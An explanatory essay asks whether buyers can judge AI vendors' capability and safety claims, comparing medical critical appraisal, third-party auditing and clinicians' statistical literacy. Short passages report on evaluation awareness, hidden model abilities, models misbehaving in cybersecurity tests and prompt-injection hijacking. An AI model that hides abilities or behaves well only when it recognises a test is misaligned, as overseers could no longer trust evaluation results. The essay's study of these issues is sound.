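# Can users learn to judge AI companies' claims about what their models can do and how safe they are?

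## AI companies' claims and the medical practice of critical appraisal

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models also produce most of the public evidence about what those models can do and how safe they are. Downstream users, the people or organisations that choose, buy or rely on an AI model they did not build, read that evidence when deciding what to use. They include a hospital looking for software to summarise patients' notes, a city that wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions, a software firm that wants help writing code, and a person choosing a subscription. A vendor is a company that develops a model or sells a product built on one.

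Few downstream users can rerun a vendor's tests, so they need to read the results well. Doctors have been in a similar position for decades. Drug manufacturers pay for many of the trials of their own drugs, and since the early 1990s medical teachers have trained doctors to judge such studies for themselves. This skill is called critical appraisal, and it means systematically judging whether evidence is valid, what it shows and whether it applies to one's own case.

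### What vendors publish

The shortest of the documents is the launch post, a web page that announces a new model and usually includes a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets readers compare models on the same work. In October 2026, for example, Cognition, which sells the AI coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode 2.0 to test whether maintainers of real software projects would accept code written by a model. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours on every task. Some of the grading criteria are "blocking," meaning that a solution that fails one scores zero, however good the rest of it is.

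AI companies publish longer documents alongside the launch post. A model card is a vendor's published account of a model's uses, test results, limits and safety measures, and a system card does the same for a whole product. *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (Workroom Productions, 2026), an exercise for professional software testers, quotes the research paper that proposed model cards. That paper described short documents that would give test results for different groups of people (by age, sex or skin type, for instance) and state what the model was for. The documents have since grown. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, gave six pages to assessment and benchmarks in its system card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 ran to more than 200 pages. Workroom Productions warned the testers that they could not hope to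 understand such a card in a few minutes.

As system cards have grown longer, they have also covered more subjects. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November 2026 system card, works through chapters on cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, hidden instructions that can hijack a model while it works, honesty, and the model's welfare. A hospital manager would need only some of these chapters and would have to know which ones.

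Some vendors also publish safety reports, in which they argue that their models are unlikely to cause serious harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument there is a chain of eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, and another is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report then lists limitations, including the possibility that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is more common than Anthropic believes. Test results would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test.

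### Capability claims and safety claims

Vendors make two kinds of claims, which need different kinds of checking. A capability claim is about what a model can do and usually includes a number. For example, a table in Anthropic's launch post *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) gave Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0. Vonk's blog post *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026) compared the table with Anthropic's other pages and pointed out that the model reached this score only at its highest effort setting. At the High setting it scored 45.3%, about the same as the best result of a cheaper Anthropic model, Opus 5.5. Vonk also noted that Anthropic had measured all fourteen rows of the table itself. Results reported by a model's developer are called first-party results. Third-party results come from someone independent of the developer, such as the 45.5%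 that Cognition reported for Opus 5.5 on its own benchmark.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, contains one of the plainest safety claims. In it, the company assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic had made this change in its risk report of 14 August, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*; in February the rating had been "very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it had disclosed incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

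Anthropic's staff arrived at the word "low" by weighing many test results together with assumptions about what those tests could have missed. Somebody with the benchmark and access to the model can rerun a capability test and compare the numbers, but a reader who doubts "low" has to go through the whole argument. Outside experts do this on the vendor's terms. Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the misalignment section. They state at the start of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

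When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it made claims about both capability and safety on the same page. It described the model as the best available on nearly all the benchmarks it had tried, and reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model. It also cited a customer, the payments company Stripe, which had reported that Fable 5 made a change throughout a program of 50 million lines in one day, and that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. Doctors would class Stripe's account as a case report. It shows that something happened once, at one firm, and the two months are an estimate of what would have happened without the model.

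### How doctors came to appraise evidence

Doctors once settled most questions of treatment by experience, by reasoning from how the body works, or by asking a senior colleague. In the early 1990s a group centred on McMaster University in Canada argued that this was not enough. Guyatt, Cairns and colleagues (1992) made the case in *Evidence-Based Medicine*, a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They wanted doctors to learn to search the research literature efficiently and to apply formal rules to judge what they found. They described how they taught both skills to junior doctors in their own hospital programme, partly through a weekly half-day of classes.

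The group had several reasons. Studies of medical practice had shown that treatment varied from doctor to doctor and that experts' advice often lagged far behind the research or contradicted it. The randomised trial had also become the main way of finding out whether a treatment works, as the review *The need for evidence-based medicine* (1995) records. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance which patients receive the new treatment and which receive the usual one or a dummy pill. Chance tends to spread the sicker, older or more hopeful patients evenly over the groups, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Doctors also had too much to read. British hospital doctors faced a growing mass of information, "much of it invalid or irrelevant to clinical practice", according to *Evidence based medicine* (1995), an article in the *British Medical Journal*.

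In 1993 the Canadian group began a series of guides for working doctors. In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, Oxman, Sackett and Guyatt said the series would be about "using, not doing, research", and gave the example of a family doctor with two hours a week to spend in a hospital library. The doctor turns a worry about a patient into a question that research can answer by naming the type of patient, the treatment or test, and the outcome that matters. The doctor then looks for a study and asks three questions about it.

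The first question in critical appraisal is "Are the results of the study valid?", because a badly designed study can mislead whatever its numbers are. For a treatment, Oxman and colleagues gave two quick checks: whether the researchers assigned treatments at random, and whether they accounted for every patient who entered the trial. For a diagnostic test, the researchers should have compared it, independently and blindly, with a trusted reference method, and tried it on the sort of patients who will take it in practice. A doctor can often make these checks from a study's abstract and stop reading if the study fails them.

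When doctors ask "What are the results?", they want to know how large the effect is and how certain. In a well-run trial, researchers name a primary outcome in advance, the one result by which they will judge the treatment, such as the number of deaths within a year. Researchers who measure twenty things and choose afterwards will nearly always find one that looks good. Doctors also need the confidence interval, a range around the measured result that allows for chance. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. AI scores sometimes come with such intervals too. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable 5.2's rating in building three-dimensional scenes. Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 1,204 points, had an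 interval of 1,176 to 1,232. The two ranges do not overlap, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for Fable's lead. Opus 5.5 had 1,202 points, and a two-point gap is too small to be a reason to choose Sonnet over it.

When a study evaluates a test or an alarm, doctors most need to know the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. Many people find it easier to grasp as natural frequencies, or counts of cases, such as "9 of 98 patients with a positive result have the disease."

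The last of the three questions is "Will the results help me in caring for my patients?" The results of a trial in men of fifty may be of little use in treating a woman of eighty. Oxman and colleagues warned that the three questions usually don't have yes-or-no answers, although the doctor must still decide whether to prescribe the drug.

Appraisal also means checking the wording for spin, which is reporting that makes results look better than they are, whether or not on purpose. In a typical case, a drug fails on the trial's primary outcome, and the summary opens with a less important measure on which it did well. Selective reporting goes further, with researchers or companies publishing only the favourable results.

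Medical schools and the Royal Colleges, which set British specialists' examinations, have put critical appraisal on their curricula, and public and other funds have paid for courses for practising doctors. Horsley, Hyde and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching critical appraisal skills in healthcare settings*, found that such teaching may improve health professionals' knowledge. Some doctors leave much of the work to others. As early as 1993, Oxman and colleagues recommended databases whose editors had screened studies for validity and relevance. Such evidence, which a specialist body has judged and summarised for its users, is called pre-appraised evidence.

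### Where drug trials and AI evaluations differ

In both medicine and AI, the seller runs or pays for the test, chooses which results to put forward and writes the summary that the buyer reads. The three questions of critical appraisal apply to AI with little change. The first is whether the result is valid. For a benchmark, this depends on whether the test measures the ability it is said to measure (construct validity) and whether the model's training data included test questions or answers (contamination). The second is what the result is, which requires checking the effort setting and the confidence interval. The third is whether the result applies to the buyer's own use, which can depend on a detail reported far from the score table. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic had arranged for an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer most requests related to biology and chemistry, as a precaution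 against misuse. A hospital that chose Fable 5 for its scores could have found the older model answering many of its questions.

A drug trial measures what happens to patients, while most benchmarks record only the model's answers. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a randomised trial in which people used chatbots to work out what was wrong with a patient. Working alone from complete descriptions written by doctors, the models named the right condition 95% of the time. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the questions and to 64% when the exchange ran over several messages. When real people used the models and made the decision themselves, it was 34%, no better than for people without a chatbot. A better benchmark could reproduce the first two drops, but the last 30 points depend on what people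 do with the answers, which no benchmark can measure. Raman and colleagues caution that the share of the drop a benchmark could reproduce may differ in other settings.

In medicine, regulators also review the evidence before doctors do. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first submit its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration, whose staff review the data and can refuse approval. The European Medicines Agency does similar work for the European Union. General-purpose AI models go on sale without a comparable review of the vendor's benchmark results. The UK AI Security Institute and METR tested Fable 5.2 for safety before its release but, as Vonk observed, did not check the scores in the launch table. A firm that misreads a launch table may therefore lack the protection that a regulator's review gives a doctor who misses a flaw in a trial report.

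AI models also change faster than drugs. A drug stays the same substance for as long as it is on the market, so an appraisal from five years ago can still be useful. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5.1 was generally available on 1 September, and Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. A hospital that began a six-month assessment of Fable 5 at its release would have finished after two newer versions had come out. The tests change as well. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1 and 45.5% on the harder FrontierCode 2.0, so a buyer who compares scores from different months has to check which edition each one comes from.

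## Three views on whether users can check vendors

People who have studied how buyers deal with sellers' evidence disagree about who should check it. Some would train users to do it. Others would give users evidence that specialists have already judged, and a third group would send in independent assessors who can see what the company keeps private. Only the third group writes mainly about AI companies. The other two had doctors, patients and drug manufacturers in mind, so their arguments apply to AI only as far as the two cases are alike. Some people have also switched groups, including Gordon Guyatt, the McMaster doctor who led the case for training in 1992 and later argued against relying on it.

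### Train users

The McMaster group explained their idea in *Evidence-Based Medicine* through a scenario. A 43-year-old man has had his first seizure and worries that he will have another. In the old way, the junior doctor asks her senior, who says the risk is high but cannot give a number, and the patient goes home in "a state of vague trepidation". In the new way, she runs a computer search, finds 25 articles, picks the one that looks relevant and checks it against rules she has learned. She can then tell him the risk is between 43% and 51% in the first year, and will probably fall below 20% if he goes 18 months without a seizure. The search costs $2.68, and it all takes half an hour, including the trip to the library.

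The junior doctor does no research of her own and has less experience than her senior, but she has a short set of rules. The group wanted the rules for beginners to be "few and simple". For a review article, they suggested asking only whether the reviewers had used explicit methods to choose which studies to include. They believed that doctors who can judge evidence can also judge experts, by looking at the evidence behind an expert's opinion.

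Later supporters extended the idea from doctors to everyone. Informed Health Choices (2017), a project that teaches people to judge claims about treatments, listed key concepts with short titles such as "Anecdotes are unreliable evidence", "Newer is not necessarily better" and "Beware of conflicting interests". A reader who knew only those three would be more careful with a launch post in which a company praises its own newest model and quotes a satisfied customer.

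The project's founders include Andrew Oxman, who worked on the 1992 paper, and Iain Chalmers, who trained as an obstetrician. They regard dependence on experts as a danger in itself. In *Promoting informed health choices*, Oxman, Chalmers and Glasziou (2025) trace bad decisions about health to "uncritical reliance on poorly informed opinions". They give two examples from the treatment of heart attacks. Experts began to recommend aspirin only years after strong evidence showed that it worked, and they kept recommending drugs for irregular heartbeat for years after strong evidence showed that these drugs raised the risk of early death. Chalmers began to doubt experts as a junior doctor in Cardiff, where his seniors contradicted one another about when to intervene in a birth.

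Oxman and his co-authors think it is reasonable to rely on experts. But they complain that experts often don't give the basis for their opinions, and that nobody can judge an opinion without knowing its basis. By the same reasoning, a firm that trusts a consultant instead of a vendor gains little unless the consultant shows the evidence.

Supporters of training acknowledge its limits. The McMaster group admitted in 1992 that nobody had shown that doctors trained this way had healthier patients, and that nobody was likely to run the long trial needed to show it. They had only some short studies in which students and junior doctors learned the skills, and a comparison in which family doctors from McMaster knew more about current guidelines on high blood pressure than graduates of a traditional school. They also expected working doctors to lack time, and hoped that good summaries would help.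 Oxman and his co-authors accept that members of the public are unlikely to appraise the health information they find. They add that appraisal requires clear and complete reports, which is why researchers and editors produced CONSORT in 1996, a checklist of what every report of a randomised trial should contain.

### Give users appraised evidence

Guyatt spent seven years in the 1990s directing the McMaster programme that trained hospital doctors in critical appraisal. *Practitioners of evidence based care* (Guyatt, Meade and colleagues, 2000), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports what he and four colleagues learned from it. Many trainees did not want advanced skills, and those who acquired them often lacked the time to use them. British general practitioners seemed to feel the same. In a survey, 95% thought that learning the skills was not the best way to move towards evidence-based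 medicine, although 72% often used summaries written by other people.

The editorial divides doctors into "evidence based practitioners", who can find and judge original studies, and "evidence users", who can find and apply sources that others have already appraised, such as the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews of medical research. Guyatt and his co-authors had seen trainees with little interest in research methods become competent, up-to-date evidence users. They pointed out that even experts in appraisal had to rely on such sources most of the time.

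Twenty-one years later, Guyatt put it more harshly in *Understanding of research results, evidence summaries and their applicability* (Tikkinen and Guyatt, 2021), which calls the hope that most clinicians will regularly check studies for bias "deluded". Tikkinen and Guyatt argue that most clinicians won't be interested, and that most of those who are will never give the training enough priority. The few who complete it will often lack time to use it, and will also be the people best able to find good summaries. The McMaster programme tried to recruit the junior doctors who were keenest on evidence-based medicine, but few became proficient, and doing so usually took graduate courses. Tikkinen and Guyatt rely heavily on this experience and admit that formal evaluations are scarce. Guyatt also declared that he is a consultant for UpToDate, which provides the kind of summaries the article recommends,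 though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Tikkinen and Guyatt would still teach doctors once how to look for bias, so that the process is not a "black box" when they later accept other people's judgements. They would spend the rest of the teaching time on the size of effects. A drug that cuts a risk by 25% may lower it from 40% to 30% or from 4% to 3%, and a patient might sensibly take it in the first case and refuse it in the second.

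The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposes helping people in a different way, by changing how researchers present the numbers. He blames many misreadings on the format of the statistics, such as conditional probabilities where natural frequencies would be clearer. Working in the same tradition, Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023) found in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* that medical students did best with both the clearer format and an hour of training. They want to make the format compulsory for medical test results. A similar rule for AI would require the vendor of a fraud detector to state how many alarms it raised and how many of them were correct.

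Those who favour appraised evidence still see a need for skilled readers. Guyatt and his colleagues gave two reasons in 2000. Someone may try to change doctors' habits to sell a drug or save money, and doctors with advanced skills can tell whether the evidence supports the change. Sometimes no summary of the evidence exists. The second problem could be serious for AI, because summaries take time to write and update. Oxman and his colleagues cite a study which found that only 43% of the Cochrane reviews published in 2010 had been updated by June 2017. Very few of the updates changed a conclusion, so doctors who used an old review usually lost little. But someone choosing an AI model from a seven-year-old review would be reading about products no longer sold.

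By 2026 supporters of training and supporters of appraised evidence nearly agreed. *Teaching Evidence Based Practice in 2026*, by Innocenti, Guyatt and colleagues including Glasziou (2026), calls for "tiered" appraisal. All health professionals would learn to check whether a summary is current, rests on a well-conducted review of the evidence, and gives harms as well as benefits. They would need deeper skills when trustworthy guidance is missing, out of date, inconsistent or inapplicable to the case. The paper also calls for them to trace the main claims in an AI tool's answer back to trustworthy sources before acting on it.

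### Put the check elsewhere

Training and summaries both depend on what vendors publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, a group of more than 40 researchers, argue that published information will never be enough to judge the most advanced AI models. They propose that independent auditors use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to assess their practices against relevant standards. The auditors would then publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, much as accountants do for company finances.

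The argument starts with developers' good reasons for keeping some details private. A full account of how to misuse a model to make a biological weapon could help someone make one, and other details are trade secrets. Even if everything were public, most readers would need an expert to interpret it. A company that assesses itself is also under commercial pressure to find that its product is ready. Brundage and his co-authors cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting manufacturers certify too much of their own work.

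Testing the public product may also mislead an outsider. A developer usually has many models at once, some for internal use only, and the public one may be the best behaved. The product's behaviour also depends on its filters, its tools and which model answers each question, and the company can change any of these after a test, making the results unreliable. Brundage and his co-authors warn that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks, and want its conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change.

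They describe four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditors see and how far they have to take the company's word.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one AI system, plus a small amount of private information about it | Possible, with early trials complete |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internal workings, safety documents and records of decisions; interviews with staff | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
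| 3, high | Several years | The system's full internal workings and any other area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and management, with checks for active deception | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and his co-authors recommend level 1 as the starting point for all developers of frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the leading ones. They say audits at these levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception by a company. For now, auditing would reduce the need to trust vendors but not remove it. The group counts METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first level 1 audits. Developers can now strongly influence when such reviews happen, what they cover and whether they are published, as Anthropic's veto over METR's 2026 review illustrates.

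Brundage and his co-authors want private auditors to check AI companies under public oversight. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees accountants in the United States, would set standards, subject to government approval, and could take away an auditor's accreditation. They also want governments to require audits before buying AI, especially for health and defence. They discuss a general legal duty for all frontier developers but do not recommend a specific form of it. One precedent they cite is drug approval, which the United States made compulsory only after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

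They concede several points to the other camps. Tests by outsiders without special access have value, and companies should publish more than they do. A hospital cannot learn from an audit of a developer whether a model suits its wards, so somebody must still assess the model there. People who read an audit must also understand what it covers. In finance, many people believe an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. Brundage and his co-authors cite the scandals at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard to show what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their income. Several of the paper's authors work at METR or Apollo Research, which already assess AI models and could gain work from the plan, although the paper states that not every author endorses every claim in it.

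### Where the three views disagree

The three camps disagree on five points, starting with whether people can learn to appraise claims and keep the skill. Tikkinen and Guyatt doubt that most doctors can. But Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* that African secondary-school students who had taken ten lessons still did better than other students on a test a year later. These two views concern different skills. Noticing that a claim rests on an anecdote is much easier than finding the bias in a trial's methods, and a pupil who can spot an anecdote in a test may not do so as an adult with a contract to sign.

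Researchers also disagree about whether training protects readers from spin. Guyatt and his co-authors expected skilled doctors to see through attempts to sway them. Peer review, in which researchers check one another's papers before publication, gives some reason to doubt this. The *British Medical Journal* put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to about 600 reviewers, who found about a third of the errors on average. Oxman and his co-authors, who describe the experiment, add that reviewers also miss spin and that training may do little to improve their work. But most reviewers are volunteers without formal training, so the experiment is a poor guide to what thorough training could achieve.

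The camps also disagree about whether the documents contain what an appraiser needs. Medical journals have had the CONSORT checklist since 1996, and in 2004 leading editors announced that they would consider only publicly registered trials, yet trial reports still have important gaps. AI developers face looser expectations. Brundage and his co-authors found that system cards often leave out details of method and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators. A trained reader can notice these omissions but cannot supply the missing information. Supporters of training could reply that a buyer who knows what is missing can ask the vendor for it before signing.

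Advocates of auditing think that outsiders lack the information to judge safety claims. Under their plan, the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would see the full audit report, while the public would get a summary of its scope, level and conclusions. Readers of the summary would have an expert opinion without most of the evidence behind it, which is what Oxman and his co-authors warn against. Brundage and his co-authors would require auditors to disclose financial ties and give their reasoning in the full report, so that another auditor with the same access could repeat the main steps. Ordinary users could not follow the argument themselves, so they would have to trust that system.

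Nobody has settled whether better appraisal would change what people buy or how vendors behave. Guyatt and his co-authors thought habit, local custom and marketing often influence doctors more than evidence does. The measures that did change doctors' behaviour included computer reminders, conversations with an expert and restricted lists of drugs, none of which requires a doctor to read a study. An employer could similarly draw up a list of approved AI models. Brundage and his co-authors have more confidence in buyers, provided that buyers have audits to go by. Without audits, they argue, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one and spend less on safety. Yet they doubt that customers alone can discipline the industry, since some developers hardly sell to businesses. One of their examples, Safe Superintelligence, was not prioritising the release of any product, so customers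 could not put pressure on it.

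## What clinicians understand of the statistics they read

Doctors are a test case for whether training is enough to let buyers check a vendor's figures, in their case a drug company's. They learn some statistics at medical school, and their profession has taught critical appraisal for more than thirty years. Researchers have tested them since the 1970s, mostly with short quizzes on the numbers in medical journals, and most of the scores are low.

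### Scores on short tests

Windish, Huot and Green (2007), in *Medicine Residents’ Understanding of the Biostatistics and Results in the Medical Literature*, tested residents, who are doctors training in a specialty, at 11 programmes in Connecticut. To choose their questions, they counted which statistical methods came up most in all 239 research articles that six general medical journals published in the first three months of 2005. They wrote 20 multiple-choice questions, none of which needed a calculation. The 277 residents who took the test got 41% right on average, and ten doctors with research training got 72%.

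The residents did much better on some questions than on others. Most (87%) knew why researchers run double-blind studies, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the treatment, and 82% correctly answered a question about relative risk, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. Only 59% understood a P value, the probability of seeing a result at least as large as the observed one if the treatment did nothing. Only 12% could say what a 95% confidence interval implied about statistical significance. Several of the worst scores were on naming the right statistical method, which readers often don't need to do. Understanding confidence intervals matters more, for instance when comparing two AI models' scores.

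Residents further along in their training did worse, with third-years scoring 38% compared with 46% for those just starting. Windish and colleagues suggest that doctors forget knowledge they aren't required to use, but the study tested different residents at each stage rather than following the same ones over time.

*Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents* (Msaouel, Kappos and colleagues, 2014) reports answers from 153 of 200 residents chosen at random from eight hospitals in Athens. They got an average of 2.1 out of seven questions right. Two residents got all seven right and 29 got none. Each question offered three answers and the option "I do not know and do not wish to guess", so guessing blindly every time would have given an average of 2.3.

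The residents did worst on a question about a correlation of 0.29 with a P value below 0.001. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0.29 is weak. The tiny P value means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the link. Of the residents, 63% called the correlation strong and 15% answered correctly. Readers of AI benchmarks can make the same mistake, because even a trivial gap between two models becomes statistically significant if the test has enough questions.

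A third of the residents chose the statement that there is a 95% likelihood that the true value lies inside a 95% confidence interval, and Msaouel and colleagues counted this as correct. Strictly, that answer is also wrong, because the 95% is the share of such intervals that would contain the true value if the study were repeated many times.

### Why better survival does not prove that screening works

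Misreading a statistic can change what a doctor recommends. Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?*, asked 412 primary care physicians in the United States what would prove that a cancer screening test, which is given to people without symptoms, saves lives. Of these physicians, 76% said it would be proof if patients whose cancer was found by screening had better five-year survival than patients whose cancer was found through symptoms. Five-year survival is the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis, and it can rise even when screening saves no lives.

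Suppose that everyone in a group of patients dies of cancer at 70. If symptoms lead to the diagnosis at 67, nobody lives another five years, so five-year survival is 0%. If screening finds the same cancers at 60, five-year survival is 100%, even though everyone still dies at 70.

Screening also finds cancers that would never have done any harm. Suppose 1,000 people have a dangerous cancer and 400 are alive five years later, a survival rate of 40%. If screening then finds 2,000 more people with harmless cancers, all of whom are alive five years later, the survival rate rises to 80% (2,400 out of 3,000), though the same 600 people have died.

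Researchers avoid both problems by randomly assigning people to screening or no screening and comparing deaths from the cancer among everyone in each group, diagnosed or not. In the survey, 81% of physicians accepted that kind of evidence too, so most did not distinguish it from the survival figures. Almost half (47%) also thought finding more cancers was proof.

Wegwarth and colleagues then described two imaginary tests, using real figures for prostate cancer. One test raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and 69% of the physicians said they would definitely recommend it. The other cut deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people, and only 23% said they would definitely recommend it. Among physicians who thought the survival figures showed that lives were saved, nearly half estimated that 300 to 310 fewer people would die for every 1,000 screened. They had apparently subtracted 68 from 99.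 In the trial that supplied the death rates, the reduction was about 0.4 deaths per 1,000 over five years. The mistake is easy to make because subtracting survival rates is correct in a trial of a treatment, where both groups start from the same point.

A short explanation did not reliably correct this misunderstanding. After the survival example, the physicians read a note explaining that better survival does not prove that screening works. Three-quarters of them called the note helpful, but 29% said it made them more likely to recommend the test, while 21% said it made them less likely to.

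The same thing could happen to a safety figure without anyone lying. Suppose a filter stops 400 of 1,000 dangerous requests to an AI model, or 40%. The vendor then widens its definition of misuse to include 2,000 harmless but odd-looking requests, and the filter stops all of them. The vendor can report that the filter stops 80% of misuse, although the other 600 dangerous requests still get through.

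Petrova, Mas and colleagues (2019), in *Cancer screening risk literacy of physicians in training*, asked medical students and residents in Lima the survival question, and only 16% answered it correctly. The researchers also asked beforehand how far people agreed with statements such as "Screening cannot hurt anyone". The more strongly people agreed, the less well they understood the figures they then read. This correlation could have several causes, but it is a reason to worry about buyers who decide they want an AI product before they read its documentation.

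### Counts instead of percentages

A woman with a positive mammogram wants to know whether she has cancer. To answer, her doctor needs the test's positive predictive value. In an example that Feufel and colleagues work through, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer. The mammogram detects 90% of cancers, a figure doctors call its sensitivity, and it wrongly flags 9% of the women who are healthy. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the three percentages:

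(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

In natural frequencies, the doctor starts with 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. The other 990 are healthy, and 89 of those test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer. The answer is the same, but the counts make it clear that most positive results come from the much larger healthy group.

*Risk literacy assessment of general practitioners and medical students* (Friederichs, Birkenstein and colleagues, 2020) gave German general practitioners a mammogram problem stated in percentages. The right answer was 9.2%. About 24% of the doctors gave an answer between 8% and 10%, and 72% gave one above 80%. They had been in practice for 26 years on average. On a separate four-question test of reasoning about risk, the doctors averaged 2.33 and third-year medical students averaged 2.34.

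These doctors were not unusual. Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, reviewed 24 studies. In the 13 that reported how many people correctly worked out the probability of disease from a test result, the share ranged from 0% to 61%, and most wrong answers about a positive result were too high. Many doctors know what the terms mean but cannot combine the numbers. When researchers offered a choice of definitions, 76% to 88% of doctors picked the right one for sensitivity.

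More doctors solve such problems correctly when the numbers are given as counts, known as natural frequencies, instead of percentages. In 1998 Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer reported that 10% of doctors were right with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (2023), using a question about a COVID-19 test and a much larger group of French-speaking students and doctors. More people were again right with counts, but the scores were far lower than in the 1998 study.

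| Study | People tested | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 1998 | Doctors | 10% | 46% |
| Randomised trial in the review by Whiting and colleagues | Doctors | 23% | 48% |
| Feufel and colleagues, before any training | 577 medical students | 36% | 68% |
| Lakhlifi and colleagues | 681 medical students and doctors | 9% | 21% |

Feufel and colleagues gave students a different question in each format, which weakens their comparison. Students used counts to work out how likely it was that a man in a small town sang in a choir, and percentages to work out how likely it was that a poisonous mushroom was red. Some of the gap may come from the questions rather than the format. In the randomised trial, adding a diagram helped more than switching to counts. With a diagram, 68% were right when given percentages and 73% when given counts. In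 all four studies, people did better with counts than with percentages, but in three of them most people given counts were still wrong.

Clear figures can also make people less likely to defer to an expert. In *Can facts trump unconditional trust?*, Wegwarth, Wagner and Gigerenzer (2017) gave 897 German adults information about an unnamed cancer screening test. Half received plain counts of its benefits and harms, and half received the kind of figures used in real leaflets, including five-year survival. Everyone then chose whether to be screened and heard an imaginary doctor give a one-sided recommendation without numbers. Among people whose choice went against the doctor's advice, 33% of those given the leaflet figures changed their minds, compared with 16% of those given the counts. The situation was imagined, and real patients may defer to their own doctor more often.

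### The same arithmetic for an AI alarm

In an invented example, a company buys a detector that looks for misuse in the requests people send to its AI system. The vendor reports that the detector catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary requests. One in 1,000 requests is misuse.

Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are misuse, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 ordinary requests. The company therefore gets 2,093 alarms, of which only 95, or about 1 in 22, are correct. If a member of staff takes five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all will take about 174 hours.

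A vendor could describe this detector in several flattering and truthful ways. It sorts 98% of all requests correctly, although a detector that never raised an alarm would sort 99.9% correctly. If the vendor had tested it on requests that were half misuse, about 98% of the alarms would have been right. The positive predictive value depends on how common misuse is among a customer's requests, which the vendor may not know. If 1 in 100 of those requests were misuse, about 32% of the alarms would be right.

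The counts also suggest that a buyer in this position should ask the vendor for fewer false alarms before asking for a better catch rate. A detector that caught every case of misuse would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 4.5% to 4.8%. One that still caught 95% but wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary requests instead of 2% would raise it to about 32%.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful. Doctors follow a positive mammogram with further tests, and a company can have someone review each flagged request. The false alarms would matter far more if the company suspended people's accounts automatically.

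### Confidence in wrong answers

People who know they do not understand a number can ask someone. To find out whether clinicians know when they are wrong, Lakhlifi and colleagues asked 898 students and doctors to give their confidence along with each answer. One question described a COVID-19 test that detected 90% of infections and correctly cleared 99% of healthy people. Because few of the people tested had the disease, 26% of positive results were correct. Only 15% of those who tried the question came within five percentage points of that figure.

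The most common wrong answer, given by 38% of people, was about 90%. They had apparently confused the share of infections that the test detects with the share of positive results that are right. Another 11% answered about 99%. Average confidence, out of 100, was 84 among those who answered 90%, 93 among those who answered 99%, and 86 among those who answered correctly, so clinicians could not have detected either mistake from how sure they felt. People who gave other wrong answers were less confident, at about 71. A buyer who confuses the same two figures would expect 95 of every 100 alarms in the invented example to be right, and might not doubt it.

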